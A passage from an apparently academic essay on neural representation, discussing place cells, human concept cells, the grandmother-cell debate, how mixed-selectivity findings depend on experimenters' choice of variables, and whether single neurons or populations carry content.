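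The uneven pair's activity still differs across the four conditions, so a decoder given the box can work out the position. But if we plot the four pairs of rates as points, the line between the two P points crosses the line between the two Q points, so no weighted sum of the rates can separate P from Q in both boxes. A linear decoder would need a different rule for each box, and the pair looks more like a representation of four combinations than of place plus something else.

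Leutgeb and colleagues' proposal would avoid this problem if enough cells have fields in different places, because a reader could then determine place from which cells are active, regardless of how fast they fire. Whether the hippocampus represents place as a separate content therefore depends on the whole population of cells and what reads it, not on the tuning of one cell.

"Place in a context" does not work as an account of what cells represent in the frequency task, because the place is constant and only the supposed context varies. Place therefore does not distinguish what one cell represents from what another does. If "context" can include the pitch of a tone, the next turn, the rat's water dish and a hand on its back, then "place in a context" fits any cell, and no firing could count as a mistake.

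The case for representing place is stronger for populations of hippocampal cells than for single cells. Populations carry information about place, and the stimulation experiments are good evidence that groups of cells influence place-related behavior. But the same populations also carry information about speed, direction, plans and sometimes sounds, so place has no special status unless the brain uses it more than the others. For a single cell, "place" is often a fair summary of what it responds to in a small enclosure where little else varies.

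Researchers could test the contextual version by training a mouse on two virtual tracks, where the same cells have fields in the reward zone on one track and near the start on the other. If the cells' content depends on context, activating them should make the mouse lick early on the first track and run too far on the second. If activating them produced licking on both tracks, it would be more likely that the cells drive an action or signal a reward, whatever map is in use.

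## Do concept cells represent one person or thing?

A concept cell is a neuron in the human medial temporal lobe (which includes the hippocampus, the amygdala and the cortex around them) that fires to very different cues for one person, place or thing. For example, one cell may respond to photographs of an actress, a drawing of her and her written name, and to almost nothing else that researchers show. Assigning content to concept cells is harder than this example suggests, because some also respond to other people and places that the patient associates with the first person or place, and researchers can test only a tiny fraction of the things a patient knows.

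### One actress in photographs, a drawing and letters

*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports the best-known recordings, from eight epilepsy patients whose surgeons had implanted electrodes to find where the seizures began. In a first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, including some chosen after an interview with the patient. The researchers quickly identified the pictures that had made a cell respond, then showed three to eight different versions of each in a second session. Patients only had to indicate whether each picture showed a human face.

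They recorded 993 units, each either a single neuron or a "multi-unit", a signal that may combine several neurons that the electrode couldn't separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and on average they responded to only 2.8 percent of the pictures. A unit counted as invariant if it distinguished the pictures of one subject from all the others better than it distinguished any of 99 randomly chosen sets of pictures. Fifty-one units met this test, and 38 of them responded to a particular person.

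One hippocampal neuron responded to all seven pictures that showed Jennifer Aniston alone. Another, in a different patient, responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not to other images of Catwoman. It also responded to her written name.

Few cells responded this abstractly. Only 8 of the 132 responsive units responded both to pictures of a person or thing and to its written name, although the researchers showed names in 18 of the 21 sessions. The proportion was higher in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, where 86 of 314 units selective for one picture also responded to the matching name.

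### Nearly the reverse of mixing

The Halle Berry neuron responded similarly to stimuli that look almost nothing alike, whereas the prefrontal neuron that Asaad and colleagues recorded responded differently to the same object under different rules. A researcher who described the stimuli only by their appearance might say that the Halle Berry neuron responds to several unrelated things, such as certain faces, a line drawing and a string of letters. Seeing what these have in common requires knowing who Halle Berry is. Some units in artificial networks also respond to one subject across pictures and text.

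Another advantage of the label "Halle Berry" over a list of the known triggers is that it predicts new ones. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes a later recording of a neuron that responded to pictures of Saddam Hussein, to his written name, and to his name spoken by a computer. A list of visual triggers would have given no reason to expect a response to the spoken name.

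Even so, a person's name can be too broad or too narrow a description of what a cell responds to. The Aniston neuron didn't respond to pictures of her with Brad Pitt, and *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* notes that the neuron responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, when Aniston wasn't in the picture. Eight of the 51 invariant units responded to two people, or to a person and an object. Six of those eight were multi-units, though, so some may have combined two neurons that each responded to one subject.

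### Responses to associated people and places

When a cell has more than one trigger, the triggers are usually related. *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web* (De Falco, Ison and colleagues, 2016) analyzed recordings from 49 patients who each saw about 100 pictures of people and places they knew. Twelve patients rated how closely they associated some of the pictures with each other. For the rest, the researchers estimated association from how often two names appeared together on web pages.

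Of the units recorded, 261 responded to more than one of the pictures covered by the web measure. Pairs of pictures that activated the same unit were more closely associated than other pairs. Visual similarity, familiarity and broad categories such as "actors" didn't explain the difference. One neuron responded to three of a patient's relatives and to two celebrities the patient connected with one of those relatives. Another responded to two of the researchers running the experiments, but not to a third.

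A neuron that responded to one picture had only about a 4 percent chance of also responding to a closely associated one, and about a 1 percent chance of also responding to a weakly associated one.

A neuron that responds to one person or thing can begin responding to an associated one within minutes. In *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain*, Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried (2015) paired a picture that a neuron responded to with one that it did not. One picture showed a person and the other a landmark. They then showed the patient a composite image of the person in front of the landmark. One hippocampal neuron initially fired at about 13 spikes per second to a member of the patient's family and at 3.6 to the Eiffel Tower, no faster than its resting rate. After the patient saw the composite image of the two once, the neuron's response to the tower alone rose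 to 7.6 spikes per second.

Of 51 units that responded to a picture at the start, 21 selectively increased their response to the picture paired with it. Fourteen of these had responded to a person and began responding to a landmark, and the other 7 had responded to a landmark and began responding to a person. The changes coincided closely with the trial on which the patient learned the pair. Most of these changes probably don't last, since about 40 percent of responsive units encoded a new pair but only about 4 percent respond to both members of a long-familiar pair.

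### How many triggers do researchers miss?

A patient recognizes thousands of people, places and things, but a session tests only about a hundred. Suppose a patient knows 20,000 of them, a cell responds to 100, and the researchers show 100 at random. The chance that the cell responds to none of those shown is (1 − 100/20,000)¹⁰⁰, or about 61 percent, while the chance is about 30 percent for exactly one and 9 percent for two or more. So more than three quarters of the cells that responded would seem to respond to only one person, place or thing, even though each also responds to 99 others.

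Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, used this kind of reasoning to estimate what fraction of things a cell responds to. They took the numbers of cells recorded, cells that responded, pictures shown to the patients and pictures that drew a response, and calculated how probable these counts would be for each possible fraction. Their estimate was about 0.54 percent. If an adult recognizes between 10,000 and 30,000 things, a typical cell would respond to roughly 50 to 150 of them. Each person or thing would activate several million of the roughly one billion neurons in the medial temporal lobe.

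A rougher calculation from the 2005 figures gives a similar answer. If 13 percent of units respond, each to 2.8 percent of pictures, the average unit responds to about 0.4 percent of them.

Both figures may be too high. Researchers choose pictures of things the patient knows well, which are more likely to draw responses, and electrodes tend to miss cells that hardly ever fire. The estimate by Waydo and colleagues also assumes that the same fraction applies to every cell, and the 2005 data give some reason to doubt this. In the first session, responsive cells responded to an average of 3.1 percent of the pictures, or about three. If every cell had the same small chance of responding to each picture, and only about 13 percent responded to anything, a responsive cell would nearly always respond to just one. Perhaps a minority of cells have many triggers and the rest have very few, in which case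 hardly any cell would be close to the average of 50 to 150.

We therefore can't conclude from a recording that a cell responds only to Jennifer Aniston. But if the untested triggers resemble the tested ones, many of them will be people and places that the patient connects with her, rather than a random assortment.

### Does the context change the response?

Hippocampal place cells in rodents often fire differently when the enclosure or task changes. Three groups have looked for a similar effect in people, and their results appear to conflict.

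In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* (Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues, 2025), nine patients learned short stories, each with a time, a place, a person and an event. For example, a patient might hear that they went to the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas and met Jackie Chan, who liked their shirt. Each of two chosen people appeared in two stories, though in some sessions the researchers instead put one place in two stories. The patients heard and retold the stories 10 to 15 times.

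Thirty-three of 737 units in the hippocampus and amygdala distinguished between the two people or places while the patients were learning the stories. Only one of the 33 also responded differently depending on the story. The researchers could follow 22 of them during recall, and none of those responded differently depending on the story. A decoder using all the units identified the person or place with 84 percent accuracy but the story with only 46 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. The patients saw the same picture of a person in both stories, which could have made the responses look more alike, but they did not see it during recall.

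In *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* (2026), Bausch, Niediek and colleagues asked 16 patients a question, such as "Bigger?" or "Older?", and then showed them two pictures to compare. The question was the context. Of 3,109 neurons, 597 distinguished between the pictures and 200 between the questions. Some did both, but the two groups were largely separate. One neuron responded to a biscuit whatever the question, and another responded to every picture, but only after "Older?". The researchers had chosen pictures that were likely to draw responses, so a random set would have yielded fewer than 597.

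Most of these neurons had pure selectivity, in the terms used for prefrontal cells. Only 50 had a significant interaction between picture and question. One of these responded to a train only after the question "Brighter image?". A decoder trained to identify the pictures under some questions worked almost perfectly under others. This fits the abstract population code that Courellis and colleagues found in the human hippocampus.

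Separate picture and question neurons could still store which picture went with which question if they became linked. During the experiment, firing in picture neurons in the entorhinal cortex began to predict firing in question neurons in the hippocampus about 40 milliseconds later. This evidence is limited because it comes from 40 pairs of neurons in four patients, and the effect was significant in only three of six sessions when each was tested individually.

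Kolibius, Roux and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion in *Hippocampal neurons code individual episodic memories in humans*. Patients saw an animal and two other pictures and imagined a story that connected them. Later they saw the animal again and tried to remember the other two pictures. A neuron counted as episode-specific if it fired unusually fast both when the patient formed a particular memory and when they successfully recalled it. Of 585 hippocampal neurons, 136 met this criterion, 117 of them for only one episode.

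Such a neuron might be a concept cell for the animal. To guard against this, the researchers excluded responses that began as soon as the animal appeared. In a second experiment, they also showed every picture six times after the memory task and excluded responses to the pictures themselves. That left 38 of 216 neurons.

Many neurons can meet the criterion by chance, because each has a separate chance to pass on every episode. In the parahippocampal cortex, 15 of 104 neurons passed, no more than expected by chance. If the chance rate was similar in the hippocampus, about 84 of the 136 neurons that passed there could be false positives. The total was still significantly higher than chance, so the evidence that some such neurons exist is stronger than the evidence that any particular neuron is one of them. After adjusting for the smaller number of forgotten episodes, Kolibius and colleagues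 found no significant difference between remembered and forgotten episodes, so it isn't clear that the repeated firing helps people remember.

### Where the results conflict

Among neurons that respond to a particular picture, the results on stories and questions are compatible. Bausch and colleagues found that about 12 percent of their picture neurons also distinguished between questions. At that rate, a sample of 33 would contain at most one such neuron about 8 percent of the time, which is unusual but not very surprising.

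The larger conflict concerns the other cells. Rey and colleagues found no effect of the story while patients were learning in any of the 704 units that didn't distinguish between the people. At the rate in the question experiment, about 30 of them should have shown an effect of context. (A 1 percent significance threshold alone would let about seven through by chance, so the story test may have been unusually conservative.)

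Much of the difference may come from what "context" means. A question determines what the patient has to do with a picture, whereas a story adds background about its subject without changing how the patient should judge it. Cells that track the current task could therefore respond differently when the question changes but not when the story does.

Repetition might explain why only one group found many episode-specific cells. Rey and colleagues doubt that results from one-trial learning show a reliable code. Kolibius and colleagues had already argued that one-trial learning is essential to memory for episodes, and that recalling a memory can change how the brain stores it. Hearing a story 15 times also creates 15 episodes. A cell tied to the first hearing would contribute little to an average over all of them, so a repeated design could miss it. To test whether the same cell fires each time,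 patients could learn each episode once and recall it several times.

### The dispute over grandmother cells

In the 1960s, Jerome Lettvin imagined a cell that responds to one's grandmother, and Jerzy Konorski independently proposed similar "gnostic" cells. Neuroscientists have since used the term "grandmother cell" for several ideas. In an extreme version, exactly one cell represents each person, and that cell responds to nobody else.

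Quian Quiroga and colleagues rejected this version in 2005. Some units responded to more than one person or thing, and the researchers had tested only a tiny part of what the patients knew. If a cell had only one trigger, finding it among about a hundred pictures would also be remarkable. The same reasoning suggests that many cells respond to each person, because otherwise an electrode that samples a few dozen cells would almost never find one that does.

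The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers has defended a weaker version of the grandmother cell idea. He argues that many cells can be devoted to the same person, and that a cell can represent one person even if other people activate it more weakly. For example, one neuron responded to Oprah Winfrey's picture and name, and more weakly to Whoopi Goldberg. According to Bowers, it could represent Winfrey alone, and the response to Goldberg could be incidental. *The Value of Failure in Science* objects that showing grandmother cells are possible isn't enough to make the idea a success. Quian Quiroga, in *Gnostic cells in the 21st century*, compares concept cells with these older proposals and emphasizes the role of concept cells in forming memories.

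Much of the dispute is about the definition. Both sides can accept that the neuron responded to both women, and more strongly to Winfrey. The substantive disagreement is over whether the rest of the brain uses the weaker response. In some cells, the weaker response is nearly as strong as the other. In the 21 units that learned a new pair, a decoder's accuracy at telling the two pictures apart fell from 72 to 56 percent after learning, where chance is 50 percent. A later neuron would have little basis for ignoring the weaker response of one of these units.

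### A person, a cluster, an index or part of a code

Suppose a cell responds to an actress, and researchers show the patient one of her co-stars. The table gives four accounts of what the cell represents and what its response to the co-star would count as under each.

| What the cell represents | It fires to the co-star | It doesn't fire to the co-star |
|---|---|---|
| The actress | Wrong, unless the patient is thinking of her | Correct |
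| A cluster of associated people | Correct | A miss |
| One remembered episode | Correct if the patient is recalling it | Correct if the patient isn't recalling it |
| Nothing by itself | Neither right nor wrong | Neither right nor wrong |

The low rate of responses to associates counts against the view that the cell represents a cluster of associated people. If a cell represented everyone closely associated with the actress, it would fail to respond to about 96 percent of them. A defender could define the cluster as just those people to whom the cell responds, but then the cell could never misrepresent who belongs.

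The third account comes from the indexing theory of the hippocampus, which Kolibius and colleagues favor for the cells they found. An index cell would point to the parts of the brain that store the elements of an episode, somewhat as an entry in a book's index points to pages without repeating their contents. *Two kinds of memory signals in neurons of the human hippocampus* reports that a memory signal for individual words appeared only in the hippocampus, which gives the theory some support.

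Index cells should have no preferred subject until the brain assigns them to an episode. Yet when patients learned to pair people with landmarks, only 3 of the 562 units that had responded to nothing beforehand changed their response more for one pair than for the other pictures. Nearly all the new responses came from cells that already had a preferred subject. The index theory therefore fits the Aniston and Berry neurons poorly, though the hippocampus could contain both index cells and concept cells.

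On the fourth account, a concept cell is one member of an assembly, a group of cells that together represent a person. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* suggests that a picture or name first activates part of an assembly, which then activates the rest. De Falco and colleagues add that the assemblies for related people overlap. If 100 cells represented the actress, 100 represented her co-star, and four belonged to both groups, a picture of the co-star would activate only 4 percent of the actress's assembly. That might make it easier to think of the actress next, but it wouldn't amount to representing her, so the firing of the four shared cells wouldn't be an error.

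This account explains why cells respond to some associates but not most. A cell in only one person's assembly might still represent that person on its own, so the account doesn't show that single cells lack content. It is harder to say what the four shared cells represent, because their firing is consistent with either person.

### When is a response to an associate an error?

The clearest candidate for a misrepresentation comes from the 2005 recordings. A multi-unit in one patient's hippocampus responded to photographs of the Sydney Opera House, to the words "Sydney Opera", and to photographs of the Baha'i Temple. The patient mistook the temple for the opera house. If the activity represented the opera house, it misrepresented the temple as the opera house.

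The recording was from a multi-unit, so different neurons may have responded to the two buildings. The neurons might also have responded to a shape that the buildings share, although that wouldn't explain the response to the words. A simple test would be to tell the patient about the mistake and show the pictures again. If the response to the temple disappeared while the response to the opera house remained, the activity would seem to follow what the patient took the building to be.

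Lisa Kudrow is a different case, because a patient can recognize her and still think of Jennifer Aniston, and thinking of an absent person isn't a mistake. Concept cells also fire during recall. Rey and colleagues found this in 16 of the 22 units they could follow, and activity in those units began to rise before the patient said the name. Such a cell more plausibly represents the person, whether seen or remembered, than "this person is in front of me", which would be false every time the patient remembered the person. On this reading, a response to an associated person is an error only if something else goes wrong, such as the patient mistaking one person for the other.

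Timing can help distinguish a response to the associate itself from a memory of the original person, because remembering takes longer. In 8 of the 21 units that learned a pair, the response to the newly paired picture began later than the response to the original, as it would if the new picture reminded the patient of the old one. The other 13 showed no significant difference. For long-familiar associations, De Falco and colleagues measured an average delay of 253 milliseconds, compared with 409 in an earlier experiment in which patients recalled a picture from a cue. The shorter delay suggests that the associate can activate the cell directly.

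A fast response doesn't show what the cell represents, because a person can also misidentify a face quickly. If the cell fires to Goldberg mainly when the patient mistakes her for Winfrey, that is evidence of error. If the patient uses the response to remember that the two are connected, that is evidence that the associate is part of what the cell represents. The new responses to landmarks appeared as patients learned the pairs, which is suggestive, but the firing could have resulted from learning without helping patients remember. A stronger test would suppress the cells' response to the landmark and ask the patient who had been there. If the patient still recognized both pictures but could no longer connect them, the response would be helping the patient remember the pair, and it would be hard to dismiss as a mistake about the person.

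## How far do findings of mixed selectivity depend on the variables the experimenter chose?

Whether a neuron counts as mixed depends partly on how researchers describe their experiment. Kaufman and colleagues use a definition based on variables the experimenter defines, so a different choice of variables can reclassify a mixed cell as pure even though its responses are the same. Findings can depend on the coordinates in which researchers describe the conditions, the scale on which they measure responses, the variables they leave out, and the range of conditions they test.

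### Coordinates

Suppose a cell fires faster the faster an animal moves toward the north-east. Let n be the animal's northward speed and e its eastward speed, and let the cell's firing rate be

r = 10 + 5n + 5e

The cell has linear mixed selectivity for n and e. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees, so that u is speed toward the north-east and v is speed toward the north-west:

u = (n + e)/√2 and v = (n − e)/√2

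Since n + e equals √2·u, the same firing rate is now 10 + 5√2·u, or about 10 + 7.1u. It doesn't depend on v, so the cell is purely selective for u. A cell tuned to north changes from pure to mixed selectivity.

Axes chosen to suit a whole population are less arbitrary than axes chosen to suit a single cell. If the cells' preferred directions are spread evenly around the compass, most cells will be mixed whichever pair of perpendicular axes a researcher picks. But if nearly all the cells prefer either north-east or north-west, nearly all of them will be pure when those directions are used as the axes. This is one reason to look for groups of similar cells, as Posani and colleagues did in the mouse cortex.

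A change of variables can also remove nonlinear mixing. Kaufman and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to both the size and the probability of a reward but might be unmixed with respect to the value of an action. Suppose an animal is offered one or two drops of juice with a probability of 0.5 or 1, and a neuron's firing rate is 10 × size × probability. The four rates are 5, 10, 10 and 20, so the interaction term is 20 − 10 − 10 + 5 = 5. Because this term is not zero, the neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity for size and probability, but it has pure selectivity for expected reward, which is the product of the two.

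Researchers can always define a variable that makes a cell purely selective, just as they can always list the conditions in which it fires and call the list a feature. Pure selectivity is informative only if there is another reason to care about the variable, such as its role in the animal's choices.

Dimensionality doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. Kaufman and colleagues point out that it is a property of the points that represent the population's responses, and renaming the conditions doesn't move them.

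### Scale

Whether mixing counts as linear or nonlinear also depends on the scale used to measure the response. The table gives average firing rates, in spikes per second, for two invented cells, and their interaction terms before and after taking natural logarithms of the rates.

| Cell | A, rule 1 | A, rule 2 | B, rule 1 | B, rule 2 | Interaction in rates | Interaction in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
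| Multiplying | 5 | 10 | 15 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Adding | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 0 | −0.41 |

In the multiplying cell, changing the rule doubles the firing rate and changing the object triples it. Taking logarithms turns these multiplications into additions, so the interaction disappears. In the adding cell, changing the rule adds 5 spikes per second with either object. This doubles the rate for object A but raises it by only a third for object B, so taking logarithms creates an interaction.

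Two common types of analysis define an interaction between variables differently. In an analysis of variance on firing rates, variables don't interact if their effects add. Many statistical models of spike trains instead add the variables' effects and then take the exponential of the total, so there is no interaction if the effects on firing rate multiply. Two laboratories could therefore classify the same cell differently. Firing rates are the better scale if downstream neurons sum weighted firing rates, but that is an assumption.

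Some interactions remain under any change of scale that keeps the firing rates in the same order. With two variables of two values each, such a change can remove the interaction only if each variable changes the rate in the same direction at both values of the other. A cell that fires at 5, 5, 5 and 20 doesn't meet this condition, because changing the rule has no effect with object A and a large effect with object B, and no change of scale can make a zero difference nonzero. The prefrontal neuron that Asaad and colleagues recorded probably has this kind of interaction, if its response to the object was absent during the object task and not just weak.

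Dimensionality does depend on the scale used for firing rates. Suppose a population contains the multiplying cell, a pure object cell with rates of 5, 5, 15 and 15, and a pure rule cell with rates of 5, 10, 5 and 10. The points for the four conditions then span three dimensions. If a researcher takes the logarithms of the rates, the points lie in a plane.

### Omission

Leaving out a variable can make brain activity seem to represent the wrong thing. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* gives the example of a study of how the brain represents ripeness. A participant looks at apples and decides whether to eat them while researchers record brain activity. If red apples tend to be ripe and green ones don't, activity that tracks only color will seem to track ripeness.

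Suppose half the apples are ripe, and color matches ripeness 90 percent of the time. A response that tracks color perfectly then has a sensitivity to ripeness of 0.53, on the scale from 0 to 1 that Pohl and colleagues use. Among apples of the same color, its sensitivity is 0. Pohl and colleagues recommend using a variety of apple that can be green when ripe, so that experimenters can vary color and ripeness separately.

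Omitting a variable can make a cell appear selective for something it doesn't encode only if the omitted variable is correlated with those in the analysis. If the omitted variable is independent of them, a cell that responds to both it and one of the analyzed variables will look like a noisy cell selective for the analyzed variable alone.

Animals' movements can cause both problems. In *Single-trial neural dynamics are dominated by richly varied movements* (Musall, Kaufman and colleagues, 2019), mice with their heads held still licked one of two spouts to report whether lights or clicks came from the left or the right. The researchers used cameras and sensors to track movements that the task didn't require, such as whisking and flexing a hind leg. They then tested how well these uninstructed movements and the task variables predicted neural activity. They also measured each group of variables'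 unique contribution by shuffling that group and measuring how much the full model's predictions worsened.

| Share of variation in activity | Task variables | Uninstructed movements |
|---|---|---|
| Across the cortex, predicted by the group alone | 17.6% | 38.3% |
| Across the cortex, unique contribution | 2.9% | 17.8% |
| In single neurons, predicted by the group alone | 12.3% | 32.6% |
| In single neurons, unique contribution | 1.8% | 21.2% |

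The single-neuron figures come from more than 13,000 cells. Movements were still the best predictors when Musall and colleagues removed the video data and other continuous measurements from the model, so the result doesn't depend on describing movement in such detail.

Averaging over trials doesn't remove the effect of uninstructed movements, because mice often make the same ones at the same point in each trial. Two neurons had similar average activity over the course of a trial, but the task best explained one neuron's activity and uninstructed movements best explained the other's. The mice's movements also became more closely aligned with the task as they learned, so when a cell seems to become more selective for a task during training, its activity may reflect movements that have become more regular.

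Movement signals are present even in visual cortex. In recordings of about 11,000 neurons at a time from mice in darkness or facing a gray screen, 16 dimensions of facial movement predicted 21 percent of the population's total variation and 31 percent of its reliable variation. When the mice saw pictures, the same neurons carried information about both the pictures and the movements, but in almost entirely separate directions of the population's activity, with only one direction in common. An experimenter who omitted movement here would make mistakes about single cells, but a decoder could still separate the pictures from the movements.

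These findings come from mice, and they don't show how much activity in the monkey prefrontal cortex reflects movement. Movement can also explain a large share of the variation in a neuron's response without being the content of that response. Task signals can remain when researchers include movement in their models. *Anterior cingulate cortex mixes retrospective cognitive signals and ongoing movement signatures* reports that posture and movement couldn't fully explain how neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal region, responded to the history of previous trials.

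If an analysis doesn't correct for correlations between the measured variables, a cell that responds to only one of them can seem to have mixed selectivity. For example, if a mouse always runs fastest in the middle of a track, a cell that responds only to speed will seem to respond to place as well. *INTENSE* (2026) attributes about 40 percent of the apparent mixed selectivity in its hippocampal recordings to such correlations. The rest is consistent with genuine mixing.

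### Range

An experiment can't reveal responses to conditions it never includes. A cell that fires only for object B under rule 2 will look like a pure object cell if researchers test it only under rule 2. Similarly, O'Keefe's narrow maze arms hid much of the effect of direction on place cells.

The range of conditions also limits the dimensionality that researchers can find. Gao and Ganguli (2015) argue in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience* that recording more neurons won't produce higher-dimensional data unless the task also becomes more complex. In the simplest case, an experiment with P stimuli produces P average patterns of activity, which can occupy at most P dimensions however many neurons the researchers record.

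Time and direction vary continuously, so counting conditions isn't enough. Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, divide the range of each variable by the distance over which the population's activity stays roughly the same. They call the resulting limit neural task complexity (NTC), and prove that

D ≤ min(M, NTC)

where D is the dimensionality, measured by the participation ratio, and M is the number of recorded neurons. For monkeys reaching in different directions, the formula is

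NTC = 4T / (τΔ)

Here T is how long a reach lasts, τ is the time it takes for activity to change appreciably, and Δ is how far the reach direction must shift, in radians, for activity to change appreciably. In one monkey, T was 600 milliseconds, τ was 126 milliseconds and Δ was 1.82 radians. The limit was therefore 2,400/(126 × 1.82), or about 10.5.

| Monkey | Recorded neurons | Limit from the task | Measured dimensionality |
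|---|---|---|---|
| H | 109 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| G | 42 | 8.6 | 4.6 |

The measured dimensionality was much closer to the task's limit than to the number of neurons, and it hardly changed when Gao and colleagues discarded a large share of the neurons. They predict that recording all of the roughly 500 million neurons in a macaque's motor cortex wouldn't raise it above that limit, if the unrecorded neurons resemble the recorded ones. Low dimensionality is therefore weak evidence that a brain area is simple, unless it is well below what the task allows.

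High estimates of dimensionality also depend on the task. The 2013 analysis of prefrontal recordings gave an estimate close to 24, the maximum possible with 24 conditions, so it doesn't show how many dimensions those cells' activity would have in a task with more conditions. *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills* (Amematsro, Trautmann and colleagues, 2025) reports on a difficult task in which macaques had to track a changing force. Their motor cortex activity had many more dimensions than researchers had traditionally assumed. The monkeys controlled only one external quantity, so the number of variables an experimenter names can be a poor measure of a task's complexity.

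### How researchers can reduce these problems

The table shows whether each choice could reverse a finding. "Scale" here means any change that keeps the average rates in the same order and doesn't make different rates equal.

| Finding | Coordinates | Scale | Omission | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cell is pure | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A cell's mixing is nonlinear | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
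| A population has a certain dimensionality | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A cell fires equally fast in two given conditions | No | No | Yes | No |

Kaufman and colleagues' practical guide avoids many of these problems. They define a condition as one combination of values for all the task variables, such as a low tone at a certain noise level when choices to the left earn more. They arrange the average responses in a grid, with a row for each neuron and a column for each condition. Comparing columns gives the geometry of the population's responses, and comparing rows shows whether neurons fall into groups. Researchers can make both comparisons without deciding which variables are basic, although they still have to decide how to group trials into conditions.

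The guide also warns that neighboring values of a continuous variable, such as loudness, may produce similar responses, so ten levels of loudness don't amount to ten independent conditions. It adds that tests for groups of neurons lose statistical power as the number of dimensions grows, so a negative result means little unless the researchers have checked that the test could have found groups. When researchers do find groups, the guide recommends that they also try to decode every variable from each one. In a study of rat orbitofrontal cortex, neurons formed clear groups, but researchers could still decode every variable from every group.

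The grid doesn't prevent errors from omitted variables, because an unrecorded movement can differ between conditions and affect their averages. Pohl and colleagues recommend controlling, varying and randomizing the experimental conditions, but accept that this can't remove the risk completely.

Some disagreements about the neural code may result from these choices. Khosla, Benna and colleagues (2026), in *GAC update*, argue that many coding properties depend on the variables used to describe neural responses. They also attribute disagreements to inconsistent definitions, a lack of testable criteria, and the fact that some researchers describe single neurons while others describe populations. The group includes Fusi and Nancy Kanwisher, who is known for her work on a brain region that responds selectively to faces. They think apparently contradictory findings can often be reconciled. Better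 definitions can show that two laboratories are describing the same responses differently, but experiments are still needed to determine whether neurons in a given region form groups.

### Are some descriptions better than others?

As with concept cells, one reason to prefer a description is that it predicts responses to new conditions. If the juice cell's rate follows expected reward, it should fire at 10 spikes per second for a 0.25 probability of four drops. But "size multiplied by probability" predicts the same rate as "expected reward", just as "north plus east" predicts the same rate as "north-east". Testing predictions can therefore rule out an arbitrary list of triggers, but it can't distinguish between two mathematically equivalent descriptions.

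The most predictive description may also be of a population rather than a single neuron. *Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors* reports that patterns of joint activity in motor cortex stayed much the same across several arm and hand tasks. Earlier studies had looked for stable relationships between single neurons and behavior but found that these relationships changed easily.

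Another reason to prefer a description is that its variables matter to the animal. If the size and probability of a reward affect an animal's choice between offers only through expected reward, then expected reward isn't just the experimenter's invention. This reason depends on the task, because an animal that also had to remember the size of the last reward would need size as a separate variable.

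Correcting for an omitted variable shows what a cell responds to, which isn't always what the cell represents. If an animal relies on a cell's response to redness to find ripe fruit, the response may represent ripeness even though controlled tests would show that it tracks color.

A defender of single-cell descriptions might reply that the cell's own axis is physically special, because a researcher can rotate the axes of a population's activity in a computer, but a neuron sends other cells its own spikes, not a mixture of its spikes and its neighbors'. Kaufman and colleagues note that neurons grouped by similar responses sometimes also send signals to the same place, which could let cells with particular information play special roles. In rat recordings by Hirokawa and colleagues, for example, neurons that project to the striatum, a region deep in the brain, came specifically from a group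 that encoded value.

Each neuron sends its own spikes, which is a good reason to treat its firing as more than an arbitrary direction in the population's activity. But this singles out an axis for describing the response and leaves open which axes to use for describing the world. The spikes could represent the single variable north-east or a combination of north and east. Also, most neurons receive input from many cells, so a downstream cell can respond to a combination of firing rates that no single input cell carries.

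### Which claims about content survive?

A mixed cell may have only one content, as the research on number and size suggested. The juice cell, for example, could represent only the expected reward. A cell's purity may also depend on which variable the researcher chose, so it doesn't establish that the cell has a single content.

The choice of coordinates is less of a problem for content itself. If content is what would make a representation correct, "the animal's speed toward the north-east is 2" and "its northward and eastward speeds add up to 2√2" have the same content, because they are true in exactly the same situations and differ only in wording. Researchers' freedom to choose their axes therefore gives little support to Hacohen and Vishne's view that researchers' interests help to fix content, just as being able to measure a field in acres or hectares doesn't make its size depend on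 anyone's interests.

Whether a cell mixes variables linearly or nonlinearly is a weak guide to whether it represents a conjunction or several separate things, because a change of scale can sometimes reverse the classification. The case for a conjunction is stronger when a variable has an effect in one condition but no effect, or the opposite effect, in another. Even then, the pattern shows how the cell responds, not whether both variables belong to its content.

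Omitting a relevant variable is the most serious problem for claims about content. If an experiment tracks the color of apples but not their ripeness, researchers may conclude that a neuron represents "red" when it represents "ripe", and the two words are true of different apples. Researchers can reduce this problem by varying color and ripeness separately, but they can only do this for variables they have thought of.

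If a cell fires equally fast in two conditions, an observer can't infer from its firing alone which condition holds, whatever names, coordinates or scale the researchers use.

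## Is it the single cell or the population that carries content?

In Hacohen and Vishne's two-cell example, the cells fire at rates n₁ = (X + Y)/2 and n₂ = (X − Y)/2. X is n₁ + n₂ and Y is n₁ − n₂, so a fault in either cell affects both values. If the first cell fires at 8 instead of 7, X and Y both come out 1 too high. If the second fires at 4 instead of 3, X comes out 1 too high and Y 1 too low.

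Each cell in the pair may also have content of its own. Suppose X and Y are the values of two foods, and the rates are relative to a resting rate, so they can be negative. The first cell then indicates how good the foods are on average, and the second indicates which is better. An animal could use either quantity by itself, for example by searching elsewhere when the average is low. So the example shows that neither cell represents X or Y alone, but it doesn't show that single cells represent nothing.

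If the animal needs X and Y themselves, the relevant feature is a direction in the space of the two cells' joint activity. Raising X by 2 moves the pair's activity by (1, 1), and raising Y by 2 moves it by (1, −1). These directions are perpendicular, and neither lies along a single cell's axis.

### From neurons to populations

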